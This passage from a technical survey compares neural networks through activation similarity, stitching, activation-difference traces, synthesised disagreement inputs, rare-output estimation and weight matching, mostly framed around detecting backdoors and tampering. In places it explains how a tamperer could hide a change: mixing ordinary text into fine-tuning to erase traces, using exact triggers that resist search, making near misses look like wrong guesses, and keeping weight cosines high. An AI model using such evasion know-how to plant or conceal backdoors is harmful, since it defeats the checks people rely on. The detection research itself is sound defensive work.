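| Training seed (image classifiers) | corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

The probes in the first two rows measure abilities on ordinary text, while the other rows concern out-of-distribution accuracy. The HANS result is direct evidence against the strong claim. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models were almost equally accurate on MNLI, the ordinary collection. But the more a model's activations on MNLI sentences differed from those of the model that did best on HANS, the worse it tended to do on HANS.

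This correlation depended heavily on the layer. For CKA it was 0.36 in the first layer, rose to 0.66 in the seventh and fell to 0.19 in the twelfth and last. PWCCA still reached 0.57 in the last layer. Many comparisons, including most of the ReSi benchmark, use only the last layer, where CKA would have missed most of the signal.

Ding and colleagues needed HANS scores to choose the reference model in step 3, although they calculated the dissimilarities without any HANS sentences. Someone with only MNLI could therefore learn that two models differ, but not which of them will fail on HANS.

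The last three rows of the table form what Ding and colleagues call a challenge set, because no measure did well on it. For the two language tests, they took ten existing copies of a smaller, eight-layer BERT, pretrained with different seeds, and fine-tuned each with ten further seeds, giving 100 models. One test replaces words with their opposites and the other requires reasoning about quantities. Accuracy on both varied considerably between models, but the activations on ordinary sentences did little to predict it. For the image classifiers, the correlation for Procrustes ranged from −0.23 to 0.17 across 19 types of corruption.

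The measures failed less badly on the antonym test than on the numerical test. On the numerical test, most layers gave correlations indistinguishable from zero. On the antonym test, the Procrustes correlation was significant at the 5% level in seven of the eight layers. These significance tests overstate the evidence, though, because they treat the 100 models as independent when each group of ten shares a pretrained parent.

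Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less here than on HANS, where it ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, or that variation from pretraining and fine-tuning together is harder to account for. The second explanation seems plausible, because models with different pretraining differ in many ways unrelated to antonyms, and a single score combines all of those differences.

### Fusing the layers of a network

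Comparing one layer at a time may miss information that is spread across several. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine the layers of each network into one matrix and then compare the two matrices with CKA. They start by rewriting each centred similarity matrix $HKH$ as a table of probabilities:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \alpha\,HKH, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{N\max_{i,j}|(HKH)_{ij}|}$$

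Each row of $P$ adds up to 1 and has no negative entries, so $P_{ij}$ can be treated as the probability that a random walk among the inputs moves from input $i$ to input $j$. The walk tends to move between inputs that the layer represents similarly. Using $P$ changes nothing for a single layer, because centring removes the added constant and $\alpha$ cancels in the division. The new step is to multiply the tables of all the layers, $P_n \cdots P_2 P_1$, so that the walk takes one step for each layer. Similarities that several layers share remain stronger after the multiplication than those found in only one.

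The earlier example of two units on four inputs shows this. The unit $u$, with activations $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, gives a walker at $a$ equal chances of staying there or going to $b$. The unit $v$, with activations $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, gives it equal chances of staying at $a$ or going to $c$. If these were two layers of one network, the product would send the walker to each of the four inputs with probability 0.25. The layers share no similarity structure, so the product has none to compare.

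This method gave the highest correlations on both language tests in the challenge set when it used all eight layers of the small BERT models. The table also includes Kendall's $\tau$, another rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

| | Antonym, Spearman | Antonym, Kendall | Numerical, Spearman | Numerical, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
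| Linear CKA, averaged over layers | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| CKA on fused layers | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Khandait and Gerken swap the headings for the two correlations. Their figures for the older measures match those of Ding and colleagues only if 0.41 is the Spearman correlation and 0.29 is Kendall's $\tau$.

These correlations are still weak. A Spearman correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the variance in the ranks, and 0.20 accounts for 4%. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.29 means the dissimilarities put two randomly chosen models in the right order of accuracy about 64% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary CKA and 50% for guessing. With only 100 models, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.1.

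The comparison also favours the new method because it sets one score fused from all the layers against an average that includes the worst layers. On the antonym test, the best single layer was the sixth, where PWCCA reached 0.35. On the numerical test, CKA in the sixth layer reached 0.26, higher than the fused score. But nobody could have known in advance to choose that layer, so fusing still has a practical advantage.

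Fusing doesn't always help. On the ReSi benchmark, Khandait and Gerken used it to predict differences in ordinary accuracy between BERT models. The correlation was 0.43 for film reviews but −0.09 for MNLI. They never combined more than eight layers, because long products approach a table of equal probabilities. Fusing also emphasises what the layers share, so it could make a mechanism that affects only one layer harder to detect.

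### Splicing one BERT into another

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, used McCoy and colleagues' models to find where in the network good and bad generalisers diverge. They chose the ten models with the highest accuracy on HANS's word-overlap sentences and the ten with the lowest, though even the best were right only about half the time.

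Their main tool was stitching. They ran a sentence through the first few layers of one model, passed the activations unchanged to the remaining layers of another, and measured how accurately the spliced model classified MNLI examples. If the two models represent sentences in the same way at the splice, accuracy should barely drop. Passing the activations on unchanged makes sense only because all the models came from one pretrained BERT, and fine-tuning doesn't seem to reorder the neurons. Splicing unrelated models would require an extra layer trained to translate between them.

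Splices in the early layers barely reduced accuracy, whichever models were involved. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model, splicing a good generaliser to a bad one reduced accuracy significantly, while splicing two models from the same group still had little effect. CKA on MNLI sentences also showed lower similarity between the groups than within them, but only in the later layers. Brown and colleagues conclude that the models build much the same features in the early layers and adopt or avoid the shortcut in layers near the end.

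Ding and colleagues got their strongest correlations from the middle layers of the same models, and with CKA the last layer gave the weakest. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Brown and colleagues compared only the extremes, used the debiased estimator, and recorded each block's output before the network added it to the running total from earlier blocks. Still, the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about using either result to locate the shortcut.

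Stitching is an intervention, like copying activations between runs, so even on ordinary sentences it might activate a mechanism that is silent otherwise.

Brown and colleagues already knew which models belonged to which group and didn't try to recover the groups automatically. Their result shows that ordinary sentences contain enough information to separate the extremes on average, but not that a researcher could pick out a bad generaliser without labelled examples of both kinds.

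### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a single subject can leave a readable trace. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as ones about baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice, and six had learned to play a guessing game in which they kept a word secret. The last had trained only on lists of numbers known to instil a love of cats.

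The method needs the original model but none of the fine-tuning data:

1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens (words or parts of words).
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts: $\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{orig}}_j(x_n)\big)$.
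3. Translate $\bar\delta_j$ into words. To do this, insert it into the model's activations during a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens, and see which tokens it predicts.
4. Add a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday questions, and read the answers.

For the cat-loving model, the third step produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the difference added, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist led to "a cozy cat coffee". At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and type of training.

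To measure how useful this was, Minder and colleagues asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained for. GPT-5 received the results of the third and fourth steps in some runs and could only question the models in others. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 usually meant the answer had identified the general subject.

| Information available | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
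|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 questions to both models | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |

Linear CKA could miss most of such a trace. If fine-tuning added exactly the same vector to the activations for every text, centring would remove that vector and CKA would be 1. RSA with Euclidean distances would also miss the shift, because moving all the points together doesn't change the distances between them. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's detects the shift, but makes sense only when the two models' neurons correspond, as they do for a model and its fine-tuned copy.

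Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by behaving as though every text were about cakes. They tested this on three models by replacing the component of the fine-tuned activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's. All three then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. Two also predicted ordinary text better, as overfitting would imply. The third, a Gemma model, predicted ordinary text slightly worse, but replacing its activations along other directions did similar harm.

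If that explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers mixed increasing amounts of ordinary web text into 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts the average grade never rose above 2. One of the three models, from the Llama family, also became worse at learning the false facts, but the decline was considerably smaller in the other two. A model can therefore hold an implanted false belief with almost no trace of its training.

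The trace also seems to be specific to narrow training. Fine-tuning a model to be a general chat assistant changes its behaviour a great deal but left little or no readable trace. Models adapted to a broader specialist field fell in between. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that the narrowly trained models researchers often use to test interpretability methods may be unrealistically easy cases. They also acknowledge that grading by language models adds noise and that they don't fully understand what produces the trace. None of the four kinds of training planted a trigger, so it is still unknown how readable a backdoor would be.

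### What a missing trace is worth

Finding a trace can be more informative than failing to find one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a method reports a trace in 5% of unaltered models and 90% of altered ones. Finding a trace then multiplies the odds that a model has been altered by $0.90/0.05 = 18$, and finding none divides them by $0.95/0.10 = 9.5$. Now suppose that whoever altered the model mixed in enough ordinary text to reduce the detection rate from 90% to 10%. Finding a trace still doubles the odds, but finding none lowers them by only about 5%.

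A researcher with two unfamiliar networks usually doesn't know which of these detection rates applies, because it depends on how the difference arose. For the BERT models, the layer-averaged Spearman correlations with out-of-distribution accuracy were around 0.5 when only the fine-tuning seed varied, but at most 0.24 when the pretraining seed varied too. Fusing the layers raised that maximum only to 0.41. Someone who wants to hide a change can also try to lower the detection rate, for example by mixing in ordinary text. Davari and colleagues showed that further training can push CKA scores towards a chosen pattern while accuracy barely changes.

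If a model's activations differ from its copy's by more than rounding error, something inside has changed. But the two may still behave identically, since functionally equivalent networks can have different activations, as the example with duplicated neurons showed. A trace also doesn't show which inputs would make the models behave differently. In the BERT studies, researchers could connect the activations to failures only because they already had HANS. Without such a test, they would still have had to find inputs on which the models' answers differed.

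## Searching for inputs on which two networks differ

A tester who wants to keep using behavioural measures can change the inputs. The options range from test sets that people design around a suspected weakness to inputs that an algorithm constructs from the two networks. Inputs constructed by an algorithm require less guesswork but more access to the networks.

### Shifted test sets and random inputs

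A shifted test set can separate two networks if its designers guess roughly where the networks differ. HANS separated the BERT models because its designers suspected the word-overlap shortcut. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a network that has to tell pets from wild animals. Owners mostly photograph pets with phones, and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could classify the photographs by traces of the camera. Photographs of pets taken with professional cameras would expose this, but a standard set of noisy or distorted pictures might not. Golan and colleagues point out that nobody designed the standard sets to cover the inputs on which two particular networks disagree.

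Testing random inputs requires no guess about how the networks differ, but random inputs rarely contain a specific pattern. Suppose a backdoor responds when four particular pixels are all nearly white, say in the top 6 of 256 shades. If every pixel is chosen at random, each of these pixels will be nearly white in about one picture in 43, and all four will be in about one picture in 3.3 million.

Choosing a distribution that covers every input doesn't solve the problem. A standard Gaussian gives some probability to every number, so the functions $x$ and $x + 1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ from the earlier example differ on its support. But a value above 10 comes up only about once in $10^{23}$ draws. With a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, it comes up 16% of the time. To choose a suitable standard deviation, the tester would have to know roughly where the mechanism switches on.

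Networks may also discard much of the randomness in a random input. In *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022) made tiny changes to ImageNet photographs and followed their effects through the layers of a ResNet-50. Some changes were random noise, and others were realistic, such as a slight rotation or a change in brightness. They estimated how many directions of change remained distinct at each layer using the stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of changes and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. The noise had the highest stable rank at the input, but its stable rank dropped quickly in the following layers. The realistic changes mostly stayed distinct until the final classification layer.

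This suggests that noise is an inefficient way to probe the features a network uses. The evidence is indirect, because Kvinge and colleagues added small amounts of noise to photographs and didn't test pure static. They also found that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, made networks preserve noise directions more.

### Optimising an input until two networks disagree

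Golan and colleagues use the networks themselves to find informative inputs. A controversial stimulus is an input that two networks classify in clearly different ways. To look for a picture that network $A$ classifies as a 7 and network $B$ as a 3, they give each candidate picture $x$ the score

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7\mid x),\; 1-p_A(3\mid x),\; p_B(3\mid x),\; 1-p_B(7\mid x)\,\}$$

where $p_A(7\mid x)$ is the probability, according to $A$, that the picture contains a 7. They calibrated the networks to judge each digit separately, so a network could find several digits in one picture or none. If $A$ gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while $B$ gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 7, the score is 0.7. All four conditions must hold at once for the score to be high.

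The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the score fastest. Golan and colleagues accepted a picture if its score reached 0.75. They ran the search on nine MNIST models, trying all 90 ordered pairs of different digits for each of the 36 pairs of models. The search produced controversial pictures for most of the combinations they show, though it sometimes failed.

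Most of the models had learned only to assign labels. Pairing two of these often produced pictures that looked meaningless to people, though each model confidently detected a different digit. Even a model trained on many pictures without digits found digits in such images. Pairing a label-only model with one that had also learned what each digit looks like almost always produced a recognisable digit, and people agreed with the second model.

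When used to look for a backdoor, this method can find many unrelated differences or miss the backdoor entirely. Two independently trained classifiers disagree on so many strange pictures that finding one is weak evidence of a planted mechanism. A network and its tampered copy may agree everywhere except near the trigger. If the planted mechanism is a ReLU that is off at the starting picture, the difference between the networks has zero gradient there, so the search cannot move towards the trigger. In the example with $x$ and $x + 1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$, a search that starts at 5 never moves, but one that starts at 11 finds an ever larger difference.

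Failing to find a controversial input doesn't prove that none exists, because the search can miss one. If the search does find one, the tester can confirm that the networks disagree by running both on it.

### Inputs that one network represents identically

Two networks can also differ in what they ignore. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, find changes that leave network $A$'s activations almost untouched and check whether network $B$ ignores them too. Their score, STIR (Similarity Through Inverted Representations), takes five steps:

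1. Choose a sample of ordinary pictures and record $A$'s activations $h_A(x)$ for each picture $x$. The main comparison uses the layer before the output.
2. For each $x$, start from a picture $x'$ made of random pixels. Adjust the pixels by gradient descent to reduce $\lVert h_A(x') - h_A(x)\rVert$, until $A$ represents $x'$ almost exactly as it represents $x$.
3. Run $B$ on the original pictures $X$ and on these lookalikes $X'$.
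4. Calculate linear CKA between $B$'s two tables of activations.
5. Repeat with $k$ sets of lookalikes and average:

$$\mathrm{STIR}(B\mid A) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'} \mathrm{CKA}\big(h_B(X),\, h_B(X')\big)$$

CKA here compares $B$'s activations on two sets of inputs. If $B$ is invariant to everything that $A$ is invariant to, its activations barely change and the score is close to 1.

STIR can reveal a difference that ordinary CKA misses. Suppose two networks each take two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, as input. $A$ outputs $x_1$ and $B$ outputs $x_2$. If the two numbers are equal in every sampled input, CKA between the networks is 1. A lookalike for $A$ must keep $x_1$ but can have any $x_2$. If $x_2$ is chosen at random, $B$'s outputs on the originals and the lookalikes are unrelated, and STIR approaches 0.

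The score depends on which network supplies the lookalikes. Let a third network, $C$, output both numbers. Lookalikes for $C$ must keep both numbers, so $A$ gives the same output for them as for the originals, and $\mathrm{STIR}(A\mid C)$ is 1. Lookalikes for $A$ change one of $C$'s two outputs. If the new values are uncorrelated with the old ones and have the same variance, $\mathrm{STIR}(C\mid A)$ is 0.71.

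Nanda and colleagues compared ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. "Robust" networks were trained adversarially. The two numbers in a cell are for the two directions of comparison, and the last column shows how often both networks assigned the same label to a lookalike.

| Networks compared | CKA on ordinary pictures | STIR | Same label on lookalikes |
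|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 52% and 35% |
| Two robust | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 89% and 90% |
| One robust, one standard | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 | 14% and 56% |

CKA is slightly higher for the standard pair than for the robust pair, whereas STIR is much higher for the robust pair. The labels on the lookalikes support STIR's ordering. The two measures also differed across four architectures (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-16 and VGG-19). CKA was uniformly high between networks with the same kind of training, while STIR varied and was generally high among the ResNets. Networks with standard training also shared fewer invariances in their later layers than in their early ones.

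In the last row of the table, the robust network scores 0.405 on lookalikes for the standard network, and the standard network scores 0.509 on lookalikes for the robust one. Nanda and colleagues think the robust network responds to some changes that the standard network should respond to but doesn't.

A harsher test searched for inputs that gave nearly the same activations in $A$ but changed $B$'s activations as much as possible. STIR then fell below 0.1 for every pair of networks, including the two robust ones. A tester couldn't use this worst-case score to detect tampering, because nearly any two networks would score low.

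STIR might expose a simple backdoor by accident. A digit classifier without a backdoor probably responds little to the bottom right corner, so the optimisation may leave those pixels close to their random starting values, and some lookalikes could then contain a one-pixel trigger. A longer exact pattern would almost never appear this way.

### Stitching with synthesised inputs

Lookalikes can also correct a weakness of stitching, which joins the first layers of one network to the later layers of another. When the networks are unrelated, researchers usually connect them with a translation layer trained to make the combined network accurate, but Smith and colleagues (2025) found that networks relying on quite different features could still be stitched successfully.

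*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) trains the translation layer on lookalikes, which are pictures $x'$ that produce nearly the same activations in the front network as a picture $x$. The layer must reproduce what the complete back network does with $x'$. If the back network responds differently to $x$ and $x'$, the translation learned from $x'$ is wrong for $x$, and the stitched network does badly on ordinary test pictures.

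To test this, Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four front networks into the same CIFAR-10 classifier. One was the classifier itself, another differed in its random seed, and a third had learned its features without labels. The fourth had trained on pictures with an added coloured pixel that gave away the class. It did only marginally better than chance on normal CIFAR-10 pictures, so it plainly relied on the pixel.

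They measured how closely the stitched network's class probabilities matched those of the unmodified classifier. Ordinary stitching gave high similarity in the deep layers for all four networks, including the one that relied on the pixel. With the lookalikes, similarity fell quickly to chance for that network and more gradually for the networks that had more in common with the classifier.

The translation layer can also learn shortcuts of its own. In another experiment, neither network was trained on pictures with the coloured pixels, but with ordinary stitching the translation layer learned to use them when its own training pictures contained them. The lookalike method greatly reduced this effect, often almost to zero. The method doesn't help if the translation layer is trained on the correct labels, since these contain no information about how the back network responds to the lookalikes.

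One version of the method trains the translation layer to match only the back network's final outputs. This version failed when Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a large image transformer to itself, because it didn't find the correct translation, which is to change nothing. They also note that no independent standard exists for how similar two networks are, so they had to judge the scores against reasonable expectations.

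### Why robust networks look more alike on some inputs than on others

Synthesised inputs can reverse a conclusion about how similar networks are. In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that networks trained to be adversarially robust become highly similar, whatever their design or starting weights. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, using networks trained at up to five levels of robustness. They compared each pair on ordinary pictures and on lookalikes for one of the two networks. To make the lookalikes, they started the optimisation from a photograph of a different class instead of from static.

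As robustness increased, the networks' labels agreed less often on ordinary pictures but more often on the lookalikes. Robustness seems to have made the networks rely on more similar features while their final decisions diverged. Robust networks are usually less accurate, and less accurate networks tend to disagree more, but these networks agreed far less often than their differences in accuracy allowed.

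The disagreements seem to arise mainly in the last layer, which activation measures usually leave out. Among the most robust ImageNet networks, CKA and two other measures of overall structure, applied to the activations before the last layer, were higher on pictures where the labels differed than on pictures where they matched. Neighbour overlap was lower, but by less than one neighbour out of ten. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced each network's last layer with a newly trained one, the labels agreed more often, even though the new layers were less accurate.

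The lookalikes for standard networks were almost indistinguishable from the starting photograph, while those for robust networks contained visible parts of the target, such as a fish's fins without the dark water behind it.

Increasing robustness raised activation similarity on the lookalikes for all three image datasets in the study. On ordinary pictures, the trend was clear only for the full ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and a smaller version of ImageNet, only neighbour overlap was significantly related to robustness.

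### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

Sometimes a tester wants to know how often a rare output occurs, and finding an example is only a means to that end. Random sampling is expensive here, since it takes about $3/p$ inputs to have a 95% chance of meeting an event of probability $p$ even once. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing inputs from another distribution $q$, in which the event is more common, and correcting for the change:

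$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{event}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{event at }x]\right]$$

Suppose a trigger occurs in one input in a million, and $q$ is the same distribution except that it includes the trigger half the time. Each triggered input has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2\times10^{-6}$. If 50 out of 100 draws are triggered, the estimate is $50 \times 2\times10^{-6}/100 = 10^{-6}$. The typical error with 100 draws is about 10%. Random sampling would need 100 million draws to match that, but constructing this $q$ requires knowing the trigger.

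In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) use gradients to construct $q$ instead. For three small transformers, they estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They established the true probabilities, which were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, by running $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per model and distribution. Each estimation method could run the model only $2^{16}$ (65,536) times.

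One of their importance samplers picks a token more often if the gradient indicates that, on average, the token raises the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. Both beat random sampling, and the first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

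These methods require the tester to specify exactly which output counts as the event and to calculate the probability of any input under $P$, because the importance weights depend on it. $P$ must also give the trigger a nonzero probability. Wu and Hilton used artificial distributions that choose each token independently, such as random strings of English words, because there is no simple formula for the probability of real text. To compare two networks, a tester could define the event as the two choosing different tokens, but these experiments studied only one model at a time.

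The samplers must also find at least one input that produces the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reran the benchmark, and for the rarest tokens the importance samplers often found no such input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

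Other estimators avoid the search by extrapolating from activations. Wu and Hilton propose one that records the final activations for $n$ random inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. It then counts how many of the resulting $n^2$ artificial activations would produce the target token. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, this estimator never returned zero but tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent.

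Parulekar and Liu instead break the rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method fits a distribution to the activations, draws samples from it and discards those furthest from producing the target. It copies the surviving samples, moves the copies slightly and repeats until the samples produce the target. If one in ten survives each of nine rounds, the estimate is $10^{-9}$. These estimates were less biased than those from pairing, but their errors varied more from token to token. Which method scored better depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates.

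Extrapolation still misses silent mechanisms in earlier layers, because both activation methods use only the recorded final activations and the weights that turn them into token scores.

### A trigger of 40 bits

An exact pattern shows the limit of searching most clearly. Take two networks whose input is 40 bits, and let one have a backdoor for a single pattern $t$. If $s(x)$ is the number of bits in which $x$ matches $t$, the backdoor adds

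$$c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s(x) - 39)$$

to the output. This is zero for every input except $t$.

A tester who can compare outputs but nothing else learns from a wrong guess only that it was wrong. A 40-bit trigger has $2^{40} \approx 1.1$ trillion possible patterns. Trying them all at a million guesses per second would take 13 days, which might be practical for a small network. An 80-bit trigger would take 38 billion years. Short inputs to a language model can contain triggers of this size. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are about 100 times as many three-token sequences as 40-bit patterns.

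Gradients don't help here, because the ReLU is flat until all 40 bits match. Replacing it with GELU, which is smooth, makes little practical difference. A random input matches about 20 bits, so GELU's input is $20 - 39 = -19$ and its value is around $-10^{-79}$, which is lost to rounding when the network adds it to the rest of the output.

The search becomes easy if partial matches change something that the tester can measure. A tester who can read $s(x)$ inside the network needs at most 41 runs. They start with any pattern, flip each bit in turn and keep the flips that raise $s$. A looser threshold would let a tester without that access find the backdoor too. If the output started to change at 30 matching bits, about one random pattern in 900 would change it, and the tester could then find the remaining bits one at a time.

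An attacker can prevent this by making near misses look like any other wrong guess. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a network that no efficient test of its answers will detect.

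## Comparing weights and proving equivalence without a dataset

A trigger that would take a trillion guesses to find from a network's outputs may be easy to read from its weights. In the 40-bit example, the detector $s(x)$ has one weight for each bit, so anyone who can see those weights can write down the pattern. Comparing whole networks by their weights is harder, because very different weights can compute the same function, and a small change in the weights can greatly change the output on some inputs.

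### Three demands on a score

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues ask three things of a similarity score:

- It should depend only on the networks, without any sampled data.
- It should stay the same under weight symmetries. If the function is the same, it shouldn't matter whether a mechanism occupies one neuron, several neurons or several layers.
- It should be feasible to compute for the largest networks. This rules out costs that grow exponentially, and also estimates from random samples, whose error shrinks too slowly.

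They believe that today's standard networks don't allow a score that meets all three demands, though they don't prove it.

A score computed without a dataset can still count some inputs more than others, because its formula can contain a reference distribution. Tensor similarity, the score that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose for polynomial networks, weights inputs by a standard Gaussian. The choice of Gaussian matters even when nobody draws a sample. For example, the mean squared difference between $x$ and $x + 1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ can be calculated exactly, but it is about $10^{-19}$ if the Gaussian's standard deviation is 1 and about 7.5 million if it is 10.

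### The cosine between two lists of weights

The simplest dataset-independent measure writes out all the weights of each network as one long list and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It fails even on a network with two hidden neurons:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

Listing the incoming weights of the first neuron, then those of the second, then the two output weights gives $(1, 0, 0, 1, 1, -1)$. Swapping the two neurons leaves the function unchanged but turns the list into $(0, 1, 1, 0, -1, 1)$. The dot product of the two lists is $-2$ and each has Euclidean norm 2, so their cosine is $-0.5$. Two unrelated lists of random weights would typically have a cosine around 0, which is higher than the cosine between these two versions of the same network.

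Larger networks have an enormous number of such reorderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives about $10^{3498}$ for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and about $10^{55109}$ for ResNet-50, compared with at most about $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe.

ReLU networks have another symmetry, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. So multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's output. For example, a single neuron with incoming and outgoing weights $(1, 1)$ computes the same function as one with $(10, 0.1)$, but the cosine similarity between the two weight vectors is 0.71.

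The cosine can also be far too high. Suppose a clean network's weights form a list of length 30, and one of its neurons is unused, with all its weights at zero. An attacker turns this neuron into a trigger detector whose weights have length 1. The cosine between the clean and the tampered network is

$$\frac{30^2}{30\sqrt{30^2 + 1^2}} = 0.9994$$

even if the trigger can change every label. The cosine depends on how large the new weights are and takes no account of what they do. To bring it down to 0.9, the detector's weights would need a length of 14.5, nearly half that of all the others combined.

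Raw cosines make more sense for checkpoints from a single training run, because training doesn't arbitrarily reorder the neurons from one checkpoint to the next. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared such checkpoints of the house-number classifier in which they had planted a backdoor. Pairs of checkpoints that were both from before the planting or both from after it were more similar, on average, than pairs with one from each side. The difference was 0.15 for the weight cosine and 0.09 for outputs on clean photographs. A difference of 0.15 is a weak signal, and a single number for the whole network can't show which output changed.

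### Matching the neurons first

If the order of the neurons is the problem, one remedy is to find the best order before comparing. Ainsworth and colleagues developed ways to do this because they wanted to merge two trained networks by averaging their weights, which works badly when corresponding neurons are in different places. Reordering the neurons of layer $i$ with a permutation matrix $P$ (a table of zeros with a single 1 in each row and column) changes the weights to

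$$W_i' = PW_i, \qquad b_i' = Pb_i, \qquad W_{i+1}' = W_{i+1}P^\top$$

and leaves the function as it was.

One of their methods pairs neurons that have similar activations on the training data. It can treat each layer as a separate assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly and exactly, but it needs a dataset. Another method, weight matching, uses only the weights. It looks for the permutations that make the dot product between the two lists of weights as large as possible. Reordering a list doesn't change its length, so these permutations also give the highest raw cosine. For the two-neuron network and its swapped copy, the right permutation raises the cosine from $-0.5$ to 1.

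Weight matching is difficult in deeper networks because reordering a layer changes the tables of weights before and after it, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that with more than two tables of weights the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient algorithm that always finds the best answer, and most researchers believe none exists. Even an answer within a fixed factor of the best is too hard to guarantee efficiently. Their practical algorithm picks a layer at random, finds its best order while keeping the other layers fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. It usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes, but it can stop at an order that isn't the best.

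Ainsworth and colleagues tested the matches by moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and checking whether the networks along the way still worked. Without matching, performance along the way dropped substantially. Weight matching eliminated the drop for MNIST classifiers and for sufficiently wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and reduced it by 67% on ImageNet. It didn't eliminate the drop for narrow networks, and they couldn't tell whether their algorithm had missed a good permutation or other symmetries were involved. So a low score after matching doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions.

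Permutations also can't undo every weight symmetry. A neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 computes the same function as two identical neurons with incoming weights of 1 and outgoing weights of 0.5. If we add an unused neuron to the first network to make the weight lists equally long, their cosine is 0.67 in any order. Matching also doesn't lower scores that are too high. The network with the added trigger detector was already in the best order, so its cosine with the clean network stays at 0.9994.

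### Multiplying the layers together

Another way to deal with reordering is to calculate something from the weights that it cannot affect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Weight Similarity of Neural Networks via Chain Normalization Rule and Hypothesis-Training-Testing*, multiply the tables of weights from the input up to layer $l$, then multiply the result by its own transpose:

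$$C_l = (W_l \cdots W_2 W_1)^\top (W_l \cdots W_2 W_1)$$

Each permutation appears in this product next to its inverse, so the two cancel. $C_l$ has one row and one column for each network input, however many neurons the layers have.

To test this chain normalisation, Wang and colleagues made 50 tasks from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with each task requiring a network to distinguish four kinds of object. They trained 100 networks on each task. They then trained a simple classifier on 60 networks per task to identify which task a network was trained on, and tested it on the other 40. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

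| What the classifier received | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
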